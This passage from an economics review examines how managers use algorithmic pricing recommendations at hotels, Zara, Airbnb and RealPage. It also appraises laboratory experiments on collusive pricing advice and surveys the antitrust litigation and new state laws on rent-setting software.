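Hotel managers have other work besides setting prices, unlike laboratory participants, who do little except read recommendations and choose prices. Garcia and colleagues studied managers at nine hotels who received price recommendations from the same software. When the managers changed a price, they usually copied the recommendation. But they changed each price only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week.

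The hotels are family-run, have about 50 rooms each, and pay a European revenue management company a fixed fee for its advice. The company advertises how much its customers' revenues have grown, so it wants them to price well. Over about 14 months, Garcia and colleagues collected almost 6 million daily observations of the recommended and actual prices of each room type for each arrival date. They chose hotels that were not next to another of the company's clients, so coordination between rivals is unlikely to explain the results.

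### What the hotel managers did with the advice

Managers had a less than 1% chance of changing a price on a given day if the recommendation had not moved since their last change, and a more than 11% chance if it had moved by more than 10%. When they changed a price, they matched the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases where it had moved by more than 10%.

The 84% comes from cases where the price had matched the recommendation after the previous change, and a manager who has copied a recommended price once is probably more likely to do so again. In the full data, the hotels' average was 66.5%. Neither figure measures how often a hotel charged the recommended price, because both leave out days when the manager did nothing.

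When managers typed in their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of about 0.72% in that price. This is only a correlation. For example, a music festival would raise the recommendation, but a manager who had heard about the festival might have raised her price anyway.

### How effort can distort the advice

Garcia and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model in which changing a price takes effort. The manager can see the current price and the recommendation without any effort. Thinking about whether the recommendation makes sense takes some, after which she can copy it with one click. They estimate that working out a different price takes about ten times as much effort. The manager therefore leaves the price alone when the recommended change is small or she is busy.

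The company wants the hotel to earn more but makes none of this effort itself, so it would like the manager to change prices more often than she finds worthwhile. It can push her to act by exaggerating how much the best price has changed.

Suppose a hotel charges €100 for a room and the best price has risen to €110. The profit lost from a wrong price is the square of the error, so keeping the price at €100 loses the hotel €100. For simplicity, the manager has no information of her own. The table shows how much she expects to save by copying the recommendation, which is also the most effort she would be willing to put into copying it.

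| | Recommended price | Best price, as she infers it | Expected saving from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice, which she trusts | €110 | €110 | €100 |
| Exaggerated advice, which she trusts | €112 | €112 | €144 |
| Exaggerated advice, which she discounts | €112 | €110 | €96 |
| Honest advice, which she discounts | €110 | €108.33 | €67 |

If the manager trusts the software, the company gains by recommending €112, because she will then act even when she values the effort at €120. But in the model she knows that the software exaggerates each change by a fifth, and correctly infers that the best price is €110. Copying €112 would set the price €2 too high and lose €4, so she expects copying to save €96. She copies slightly less often than she would with honest advice she trusted, and charges too much when she does.

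The company can't fix this by quietly becoming honest. A manager who is used to exaggeration would take a recommendation of €110 to mean that the best price is about €108, and would act even less often. The company and its managers would both do better if the company could prove its advice was honest.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerated price changes by a factor of 1.2. If managers were only correcting for exaggeration, a pass-on rate of 0.72 would correspond to a factor of 1.39. Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to selection, because managers bother to enter their own price mostly when what they know contradicts the recommendation.

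The evidence for the exaggeration is indirect. Nobody observed the most profitable prices, so Garcia and colleagues inferred the size of the exaggeration from how managers responded, assuming that managers knew it. A manager who wrongly distrusted honest advice would also pass on only part of each recommended change. So although the model fits the managers' behaviour well, the data don't establish that the recommendations were biased.

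### The estimated gain from full automation

Garcia and colleagues used the model to simulate letting the software set prices itself. Their baseline was the profit a hotel loses through wrong prices if it never changes them. Under the current arrangement, managers avoid only 1–3% of that loss, before counting their effort. With full automation, hotels would avoid 4–36% of it.

About 80% of the gain comes from changing prices more often. Honest recommendations account for another 10%, and the rest comes from processing information without effort. Software that still gave exaggerated recommendations would do almost as well as software that gave honest ones, because a slightly wrong price today is usually better than one that has been out of date for a month.

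The gain from automated pricing varies between hotels because managers have information that the software lacks. For example, a manager may know that the chef is on leave. An automated price uses all of the software's information and none of the manager's, so in this model the share of the loss it avoids equals the software's share of the relevant information. That share was about 4% at one hotel and 36% at another.

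These percentages are shares of a loss, not of total profit, and no hotel in the study automated its prices. The model also treats each decision separately, but after a manager corrects a price, it will usually stay closer to the best price for some time. The model may therefore understate how much the hotels already gain from occasional changes. Garcia and colleagues call a fully dynamic model an obvious next step.

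### Markdowns at Zara

Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara overrode their software more openly. In 2008, Zara tested a program that recommended price cuts for clearance sales, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the pilot. Zara then introduced the program country by country but left the final decision to each country's manager. The managers' incentive pay was proportional to revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

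*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed managers' pricing decisions in Zara's winter sale of 2010. Managers charged the recommended price in 61.0% of decisions in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4% of decisions in the 22 countries with franchises. Managers who departed from the advice usually charged less. The median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%.

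Before they had the program, managers cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. This can reduce revenue. If a shop can sell eight coats at €50 or ten at €35, selling all ten brings in €350 instead of €400. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the program for each extra week the stock would take to sell out. They conclude that the old habit persisted.

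This evidence is correlational. The program may have forecast demand badly for products with a lot of unsold stock, which would give managers a good reason to override it.

Workload had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. For each additional price category in a group of products, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely. When the task was harder, some managers apparently returned to their old rule and others relied more on the software.

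Zara later changed the program's screen twice. In 2011, it began showing managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the original value of their stock. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. In 2012, Zara added the previous year's figure for comparison, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in Zara's own stores.

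Zara did not randomize either change. All the managers saw the new screens at the same time, so the estimate is correct only if adherence in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Franchise managers had started with lower adherence, so they had more room to improve. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the franchises where it had been lowest and fell by 4.7 points in those where it had been highest. Some of this pattern could have appeared even if the screens had not changed, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

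Managers elsewhere have rejected software recommendations even more often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company where, after a year, experts were still overriding more than 80% of an inventory program's recommendations.

### Short lets

There is less evidence on Airbnb's pricing tool. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2022 working paper by Yufeng Huang, who argues that Airbnb hosts also face significant costs when they adjust their prices. Garcia and colleagues also use Airbnb's tool as an example of one designed to maximize revenue rather than the host's profit, which makes its recommended prices lower.

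Suppose a host would rent out 100 − p nights a year at a price of p euros, and each night costs her €20 in cleaning and wear. Her revenue is highest at €50 a night, but her profit is highest at €60. If the tool recommends €50, she should charge more even if its forecast of demand is perfect, so her refusal to follow the advice would not be due to algorithm aversion.

### Accepting a recommended rent

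The dashboard of YieldStar, RealPage's rent-setting software, lets property managers choose "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a ProPublica article for the claim that managers accept 80–90% of recommended rents. RealPage emphasizes that managers may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations.

An acceptance rate of 80–90% doesn't show how much the software changes rents. A manager may accept a recommendation because it matches the rent she already had in mind. The hotel data show that people can copy most recommendations when they change prices and still let their prices drift from the recommended ones for weeks. Calder-Wang and Kim do not observe individual acceptances, so they compare buildings whose management companies had adopted the software with those whose companies had not.

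Their data cover apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They collected the adoption dates for pricing software by hand from industry surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, the data included about 37,000 buildings, and about a quarter of them used the software.

### Better response to demand, or coordination?

Rental software could change rents by helping each landlord respond faster to demand, or by recommending the rents that maximize its customers' joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim work out how each would affect rents and occupancy (the share of apartments with tenants).

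| | Faster response in a recession | Faster response in a recovery | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | Higher or equal |
| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents, as more neighbours adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy, as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

During the 2008 to 2010 recession, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. This is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond faster to demand, since coordination would have raised rents and lowered occupancy. During the recovery, buildings with the software charged more and had more empty apartments, which could reflect either faster response to demand or coordination.

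Landlords did not adopt the software at random, so adopters and non-adopters might have differed anyway. Calder-Wang and Kim found similar results when they predicted whether a building adopted the software from how common it was in the other cities where the building's management company operated. This helps rule out explanations based on conditions in the building's own city.

The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests coordination more strongly. Users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more nearby buildings used the same software. Faster response to demand should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. But Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that unusually high costs in those neighbourhoods could have had the same effect as coordination.

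To test for coordination more directly, they modelled how renters choose apartments in ten cities. They estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but that the apartment buildings in the data lose only about 1.3% if they all do so together. Landlords who maximize their joint profit will therefore charge more than landlords who each maximize their own.

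The model predicts a markup over cost under each assumption about behaviour. Subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives the building's implied cost. If the assumption is right, unexplained changes in these costs should be unrelated to how many similar buildings compete nearby. Calder-Wang and Kim checked which assumption came closer to meeting this condition.

From 2009 to 2017, prices set by YieldStar users fit a model of joint profit maximization significantly better than a model of independent pricing. The same was true for users of its rival, Lease Rent Options, but the test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought Lease Rent Options in 2017. For the next two years, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition.

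In 2019, coordination among users of the same product added an estimated $24.90 a month per apartment, about 1.7% of the average rent in the ten cities. For 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. If RealPage coordinated the rents of all its customers, the increase would be $53.10 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim used the higher estimate in slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, where they also warned that their results were not forensic evidence of collusion.

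Besides coordinating rents, the software adjusts them faster. Landlords without it were slow to change their rents, much like the hotel managers. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords charged markups about 1.5 times the most profitable level in 2009–2011, and only 0.7 to 0.8 times that level in later years. In Seattle in 2009, the software lowered its users' rents overall, because faster adjustment reduced them by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects were raising rents.

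An earlier government estimate of the cost of coordination was much higher. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to separate coordination from the software's other effects. It put the cost at an average of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the calculation relied on estimates of renters' responses from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised those estimates substantially.

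Even a correct finding that rents maximize landlords' joint profits would not show how that happened. For example, the software might underestimate how many tenants leave when rents rise, and so recommend rents that are too high without anyone intending to coordinate. Landlords who pool their data might also charge more because they learn that demand is strong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a model to separate this effect of shared information from collusion.

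### How work differs from the laboratory

People should rely more on advice at work because it usually contains information they lack. Participants in most of the laboratory price markets already knew what buyers would pay. The hotels' software uses bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices, which a manager would struggle to track for every room and date. But the manager's own knowledge gives her good reasons to override some recommendations.

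Defaults can increase or reduce reliance on recommendations, depending on which price applies if nobody acts. At the hotels, the old price stays in place, so a busy manager ignores most new recommendations. Once she opens the screen, copying the recommendation is the easiest way to change a price. At the e-commerce firm that Normann and colleagues mention, the default is the algorithm's price, so a busy employee will follow the software without looking. Their own participants also saw the recommended price as the default, but had time to replace it.

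Managers should also rely on the software more when their employer wants them to use it. Zara required managers of its own stores to use the program, though not to accept its prices, and they followed it more often than franchise managers, who could ignore it. The two groups differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a boss. Responsibility for the decision may reduce reliance. Garcia and colleagues point out that the person who makes the final decision usually takes the blame for a mistake, while the software's designer largely escapes it, so a manager may reject a price that she can't justify to her boss.

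Workload makes people less likely to act on advice but more likely to copy it when they do. The hotel managers showed both effects, and the two groups at Zara responded to extra work in opposite ways. Participants who set one price in a laboratory have little need to save effort, so laboratory experiments probably understate both inaction and uncritical copying.

Companies also choose whether to buy pricing software and can cancel if they dislike it. RealPage reported that 96.5% of its customers renewed in 2019. We should therefore expect its remaining users to follow recommendations more often than randomly chosen participants would.

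A landlord who charges a high recommended price also risks less than a laboratory seller, who could lose every customer by doing so. Apartments differ in location and quality, so a landlord who charges slightly more than neighbouring buildings loses only some potential tenants.

Landlords whose buildings are nearly full also gain little from coordinating with rivals or undercutting a shared recommendation, because they have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building. An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers this as an explanation for Calder-Wang and Kim's small estimate. A seller in Hunold and Werner's market could triple her sales by undercutting, while a building that is 95% full can add only about 5% more tenants.

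## Which findings were predicted in advance, and how firm are they?

The finding that collusive advice can lower prices surprised the researchers. Hunold and Werner expected both of their algorithms to raise prices, and Normann and colleagues publicly registered the same expectation for theirs. Both teams explained the result after seeing the data.

The table sets the main predictions in these experiments against the results.

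| Study | Registration | Main predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunold and Werner | None found; the article mentions none | Sellers charge more when the recommendation is higher | Supported |
| | | Both algorithms raise market prices | One had no detectable effect, the other lowered prices |
| Normann and colleagues | Yes | More people use software they can override | Supported |
| | | Access to the algorithm raises prices | Contradicted for advice, mixed for delegation |
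| Rebholz and colleagues, price experiment | The revised article cites one only for the quantity experiment | Advice raises prices | Early rise with individualized advice, on a one-sided test |
| | | Shared advice keeps more influence than individualized advice | Not supported |
| Rebholz and colleagues, quantity experiment | Yes | Advice speeds up convergence to the equilibrium | Supported, partly because firms without advice drifted away from it |
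| | | Output moves towards the advice, faster if it is individualized | Supported for individualized equilibrium advice only |
| | | Collusive advice lowers output and raises profits | Lower output in all three comparisons, higher profits in two |

The confirmed predictions are mostly about individual behaviour. People accept software more readily if they can override it, and their choices respond to what it recommends. The failed predictions are mostly about market prices. The exception is the quantity experiment, where biased advice lowered output as predicted.

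Nearly all the explanations for the failures come from a third group of findings, which nobody predicted. This group includes the wide spread of prices under RecTheory and its link with willingness to punish, the sellers who repeatedly undercut and reset the algorithm, and the punishment phases that lasted too long because people overrode the advice. These explanations may well be right, but researchers still need to predict each one in advance and test it in a new experiment.

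The missing registration matters less for Hunold and Werner's failed predictions than it would for successful ones. Researchers may be tempted to claim they expected a lucky finding, but they have little reason to invent a prediction that failed. Hunold and Werner also built both algorithms to raise prices, which is good evidence of what they expected. The missing registration matters more for their exploratory analyses, which they label as such, because readers can't check how many others they tried.

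The two failures are not fully independent. Tobias Werner is an author of both papers, and most of the sessions took place in the same laboratory in Düsseldorf (Normann and colleagues ran six of their 19 in Potsdam). The algorithms and the number of sellers differed, so neither experiment simply repeats the other, but a test by an unconnected group would add a good deal to the evidence.

### A prediction that failed

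Normann and colleagues say that their price result contrasts sharply with their hypothesis. Following their registration, they call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, and "weakly significant" if it is below 0.1. They had left open whether prices would be higher with advice or with delegation, so the lower prices with advice neither confirm nor contradict a prediction.

The researchers' prediction failed more clearly for advice than for delegation. Over all five supergames, prices with advice were 0.56 lower than without software. With delegation, prices started higher than without software and ended lower. Overall they were 0.18 higher, or 0.16 lower after adjusting for the length of the supergames, and neither difference is significant. The abstract says that prices were lower in both versions, but for delegation that holds only once people have gained experience. Emphasizing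 experienced behaviour is reasonable, but a reader interested in what happens when a firm first buys the software would conclude that delegation raised prices.

### Changes between plan and paper

Rebholz and colleagues registered the quantity experiment, listed their departures from the plan, and made their data and analysis scripts public. Some of those departures still affect what we can conclude.

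In the first version of the paper by Rebholz and colleagues, two important results were significant only on one-sided tests: the higher starting prices with individualized advice and the higher profits with collusive rather than equilibrium advice. A researcher who uses such a test must commit beforehand to treating an effect in the opposite direction as no effect. If Normann and colleagues had used a one-sided test for higher prices, they could not have reported that advice lowered prices. Rebholz and colleagues report enough for readers to work out the two-sided results, but they don't say whether they had registered a one-sided test for the starting prices.

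The revised paper makes a weaker claim about profits, describing them as only descriptively higher, with a two-sided p-value of .086 for the same comparison. But it still concludes that firms with collusive advice earned more than they would in equilibrium. Their fitted final profit was 88 above the equilibrium value (standard error 46, two-sided p of about .06). The evidence on output is stronger, as these firms ended 3.3 units below the equilibrium quantity (standard error 1.2, p < .01).

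In the price experiment, Rebholz and colleagues chose exponential curves after seeing that prices fell steeply and then levelled off, and they labelled the curves exploratory. The early rise in prices with shared advice appears only on these curves, so it depends on a model they chose because it fitted the data.

Rebholz and colleagues used exponential curves for the quantity experiment too, but had to simplify one of them. The model of the distance between output and advice would not converge unless they assumed that the distance eventually shrinks to zero. They disclose this and argue that it is appropriate because output and advice approach each other by design. But if the distance fell quickly from 8 units to 6 and then stayed there, a curve that has to end at zero would show slow convergence. The finding that firms converged faster to individualized than to shared advice depends on this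 model. When Rebholz and colleagues instead measured convergence to the equilibrium, with a model that allowed for a lasting gap, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of advice (p = .593).

The researchers also registered a hypothesis about oscillation around the equilibrium, but they did not test it because, as they say in a footnote, the models they had planned would not fit the data. None of their reported results depends on this hypothesis. The omission still matters because three firms that always follow best-response advice should oscillate indefinitely. The revised paper describes convergence under individualized advice as more stable, and testing for oscillation would have been the natural way to check that.

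The last change is that Rebholz and colleagues now treat the price experiment as a pilot, describing it as a test of the technical implementation and moving the details to an online appendix. It does deserve less weight, because it was small and the sellers changed markets every period. But its sellers ended up charging less with advice than without, while biased advice worked in the quantity experiment. The revised abstract alone therefore gives a more alarming picture of algorithmic advice than the two experiments together support, and a review of the evidence should count both.

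### Counting markets

Normann and colleagues' main price regression uses 15,300 observations, but they come from only 30 independent groups. The 3,225 choices in the quantity experiment come from 43 markets.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent observations, which is smaller than the number of participants. If one seller cuts her price to 1, her rival will probably follow, so their two low prices count as one observation. Rematching extends this dependence across markets, because a seller who was badly undercut in her first market may start the next one with a low price, and her new rivals will respond to it. Hunold and Werner therefore had 18 independent markets per version in the first supergame, but only six independent groups after that.

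A standard approximation shows what samples of this size can detect. Suppose an experiment compares two versions with n independent groups each, and the group averages have the same standard deviation in both. The standard error of the difference is then √(2/n) standard deviations. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect is

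2.8 × √(2/n).

This is about 0.9 standard deviations for 18 markets per version, 1.25 for ten groups, and 1.6 for six, though the approximation is a little optimistic with so few groups. These are standard deviations of group averages, which usually vary less than individual prices, so an effect of 1.25 is large but not quite as large as it sounds.

Rebholz and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget allowed, and registered that rule. This prevents researchers from stopping as soon as a result becomes significant, but it doesn't guarantee a sample large enough to answer the question. They had about 11 markets per condition, enough to detect an effect of 1.2 standard deviations.

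### What "no difference" can mean

Hunold and Werner's finding that RecTheory did not change the average price comes from comparing six groups with six others. The standard error was 0.90, so the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 2.5 or more, which is large relative to the median price of 4.42 without advice. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 2.2, and a rise near the top of that range would matter a great deal to a competition authority.

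Hunold and Werner reply that low power isn't the main reason for the null result, because RecTheory pushed some markets up and others down. That could be true, but it doesn't show whether the ups and downs cancel out. A wider spread makes the average harder to estimate, which is a reason to be less sure that the average effect is zero. The evidence for the wider spread is also weaker than the variances of 4.85 and 0.65 suggest. Bartlett's test, which Hunold and Werner used, gives a p-value of about 0.046 for those two figures. The test is unreliable if the group averages aren't normally distributed, which is hard to judge from six averages.

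The same caution applies to Normann and colleagues' conclusion that first-round prices no longer differed by the last supergame. They estimate that prices were 0.12 higher with delegation and 0.16 higher with advice, but the true differences could be as large as 0.45 and 0.53.

Hillenbrand and colleagues did better in their chatbot experiment because they kept each pair of sellers together throughout, so each pair was an independent observation. With 71 and 88 pairs, they could detect an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. But that is a price change of 0.7, as large as the effect of their written nudge, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size.

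Small samples also make significant results look too large. In the quantity experiment, the standard error for the difference between biased and unbiased advice was 1.7 units, so an estimate had to be at least 3.3 units to be significant, and the actual estimate was 3.4. If the true effect were 2 units, the result would usually not have been significant, and any significant reduction would have overstated the effect by more than half. The direction of this result is therefore more reliable than its size.

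### Telling people what the algorithm is for

Participants may do what they think the researchers want, a problem known as experimenter demand. The instructions in these experiments gave them many clues about what that was. In both price experiments with collusive algorithms, participants read that the software aimed to raise profits, and Normann and colleagues added that they had selected it for its performance and that using it was free. In the quantity experiment, participants saw a reminder on all 25 decision screens that the advice was "individual" or "the same" for everyone.

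Some of the early enthusiasm for algorithms could be a response to these descriptions. Adoption was highest in the first supergame, and recommended prices had most of their effect in the first few rounds. We would see this pattern if people first went along with the instructions and then started to pay attention to their earnings, but also if they gave the advice a fair trial and found that it didn't work.

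Experimenter demand is a much poorer explanation for the falling prices, because a participant who wanted to please Hunold and Werner would have charged 10. The failed predictions are therefore less vulnerable to this problem than the successful ones. However, RecSoft lowered profits after the instructions had said it was meant to raise them. Hunold and Werner suggest that sellers may have lost trust as a result, in which case a more modest description might have led to a different outcome.

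These experiments best separated the effect of advice from the effect of its description when they gave different advice under the same description. Rebholz and colleagues did not tell firms whether their individualized advice was biased, so the wording cannot explain why firms with collusive advice produced less. RecTheory and RecSoft also shared a description, though the difference in prices between them was significant only at the 10% level. In the comparison between individualized and shared advice, the label changed along with the advice, so the wording could have affected the result.

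Rebholz and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how much they trusted the algorithm. Trust averaged 3.2 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the three kinds of advice. This gives no evidence that the label inspired trust, but people can follow advice without trusting the algorithm, and their answers may reflect how the game went.

Normann and colleagues used neutral language and gave everyone the same practice against the algorithm. Participants therefore had equal experience with it, but only those with access to the algorithm read the sales pitch. The pitch was nearly the same for advice and delegation, so it can't easily explain why more people chose advice. But the instructions stressed that people who took advice would "retain full control", which may have made advice more attractive.

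When people are paid for their results, they can lose money by trying to please the researcher. Participants in Normann and colleagues' experiment earned €18.61 on average, most of it from their decisions, but the raffle in the quantity experiment was worth less than 50p per participant. Greiner and colleagues' study of apartment prices suggests that such incentives matter. Describing the algorithm as drawing on experts made people with fixed pay rely on it more, but had hardly any effect on those paid for accuracy.

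Masuda and colleagues measured obedience more directly by giving the same bidding advice in an auction where it was wrong. A pricing experiment could similarly keep the recommendations fixed and change only what sellers read about the algorithm's purpose. Rebholz and colleagues propose a related test in which participants don't know whether their rivals see the same advice.

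## What do the experiments imply for competition law and for the design of advisory tools?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. If two landlords independently decide to charge whatever the same software recommends, they have not broken this law, even if their tenants pay as much as a cartel would charge. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that most competition laws have this limit. The legal question about advisory tools is therefore whether non-binding advice can be part of an agreement.

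The advice experiments can't settle this, because the participants had no way to agree on anything. But the experiments can test the factual claims lawyers and regulators make about how people respond to advice.

### Agreement through a common supplier

In hub-and-spoke collusion, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a company that deals with all of them (the hub). Suppose a software company tells a landlord that the two landlords across the street will charge the recommended rent if she does, and tells each of them the same about the others. The landlords never speak to one another, but each acts on an understanding about what the others will do. Buying the same software without that understanding would not be hub-and-spoke collusion.

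Under EU law, courts can infer an understanding between companies from their silence. Marty and Warin describe the Eturas case, in which dozens of travel agencies used the same booking system. Its operator capped their discounts at 3%, and agencies had to take extra steps to offer bigger ones. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the cap and did not object could be part of a "concerted practice", which EU law treats like an agreement.

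American courts usually want more. Harrington (2024), in *Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, explains that plaintiffs without direct evidence of communication rely on "plus factors", meaning circumstantial evidence that an agreement is more likely than independent action. One of the most convincing is an action that would have lost the firm money unless its rivals did the same. Buying pricing software is hard to present this way, because software that tracks demand can be worth buying even if no rival has it.

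Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City ran into these difficulties. In 2023 they sued hotels that used pricing software from Rainmaker, which later became part of Cendyn. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, in September 2024, partly because the guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The guests appealed.

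In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and were arguing that the software licences themselves restrained trade. The court disagreed because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the court's remark that pricing "in a manner calculated to maximize profits is how one competes".

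### The cases against RealPage and Yardi

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software. It also alleged that landlords aligned their pricing just by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it. This second allegation doesn't depend on anyone having promised to accept a particular recommendation.

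RealPage and the Department settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. REALPAGE, INC*. RealPage admitted nothing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets these main terms:

- When the software calculates a recommendation, it may use the landlord's own data and public data, but not competitors' confidential data, apart from narrow exceptions such as some new buildings.
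- RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force.
- Software that accepts recommendations automatically must require each user to set the limits within which it does so.
- Limits on how far a recommendation can move from one day to the next must be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not make it harder for users to reject a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one.
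- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months.

The rule about equal limits matters because unequal limits can leave recommendations too high after the best price falls. Suppose software can raise a recommendation by 5% a day but lower it by only 2%. If the best rent rises from $2,000 to $2,100 and returns to $2,000 the next day, the recommendation will rise to $2,100 but fall only to $2,058, which is almost 3% too high.

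Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money comes from landlords, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*.

Several states are still suing. Those that had joined the federal case argue that the Justice Department's settlement does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's case, the judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). In July 2026 the Tennessee court ruled that the District and four states may seek fines and injunctions but not damages for their residents, whose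 claims the renters' settlements cover (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

Renters in Washington State are suing Yardi, which sells similar software. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected most of Yardi's request to win without a trial and allowed the renters to collect evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The judge wanted more facts before resolving the arguments. The RealPage settlements don't resolve them either, because a court that approves a settlement does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

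### Laws that target the advice itself

Some legislators have restricted rent-setting software without waiting for the courts. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 13 American cities and one county that have done so, though one of these laws only takes effect in January 2027. The table compares San Francisco's ordinance with the laws of New York and California.

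| | What it prohibits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Landlords' use of software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rents or occupancy | In force since October 2024 |
| New York (§ 340-b) | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendations of software that analyses data from several landlords, and supplying such software | In force since December 2025, but a judge has blocked enforcement of part of it |
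| California (AB 325) | Using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends | In force since January 2026, for all industries |

In San Francisco, tenants don't have to prove that landlords agreed on anything. Each month can count as a separate violation for each apartment, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A landlord who used prohibited software for a year in a building with 100 apartments could owe up to $1.2 million. Morgan Lewis describes several suits that tenants filed under local laws in July and August 2026.

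New York's law goes further, because it treats setting rents on such recommendations as an unlawful agreement. According to RealPage, the law applies even if the software uses only public data, and one of the law's sponsors conceded that it might cover a small landlord who asks ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet. RealPage argues that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. New York's attorney general replies that accepting this argument would undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*).

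In September 2026 a federal judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction against New York's rent software law (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

California's law is closer to traditional antitrust law. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more parties, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Sharing one is legal unless there is an agreement or coercion. But the law makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

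The two algorithms in Hunold and Werner's laboratory experiment used only past prices, which every seller could see, so restrictions on confidential data would not have affected them. Preventing landlords from pooling confidential data may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't stop software from recommending a price war whenever a rival cuts an advertised rent.

### Why would a supplier recommend high prices?

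Harrington shows that a software company does not necessarily earn more by recommending collusive prices to all its customers, even if those prices raise the customers' profits. The amount a customer will pay for the software depends on how much more profit she makes with it than without it, and high recommended prices can raise her profit in both cases.

In his model, many firms sell similar but not identical products. A firm's sales are

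a − b × (its own price) + d × (its rivals' average price),

where a is the strength of demand and b is greater than d. Without the software, firms can't observe changes in a. With it, they can adjust their prices as a changes, which is the legitimate reason to buy it.

With a = 120, b = 2, d = 1 and no costs, firms that price independently each charge 40 and earn 3,200. If they all charged 60, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each would earn 3,600.

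Now suppose almost every firm uses software that recommends a price of 60. A firm that also follows it earns 3,600, but a firm that refuses the software can charge 45 and earn 4,050. Leaving aside the value of tracking demand, a firm would adopt the software only if someone paid it 450. Firms that decide together instead compare 3,600 with the 3,200 they would earn if nobody adopted, so each would pay up to 400 for the software. A supplier therefore gains from recommending collusive prices only if its customers adopt together.

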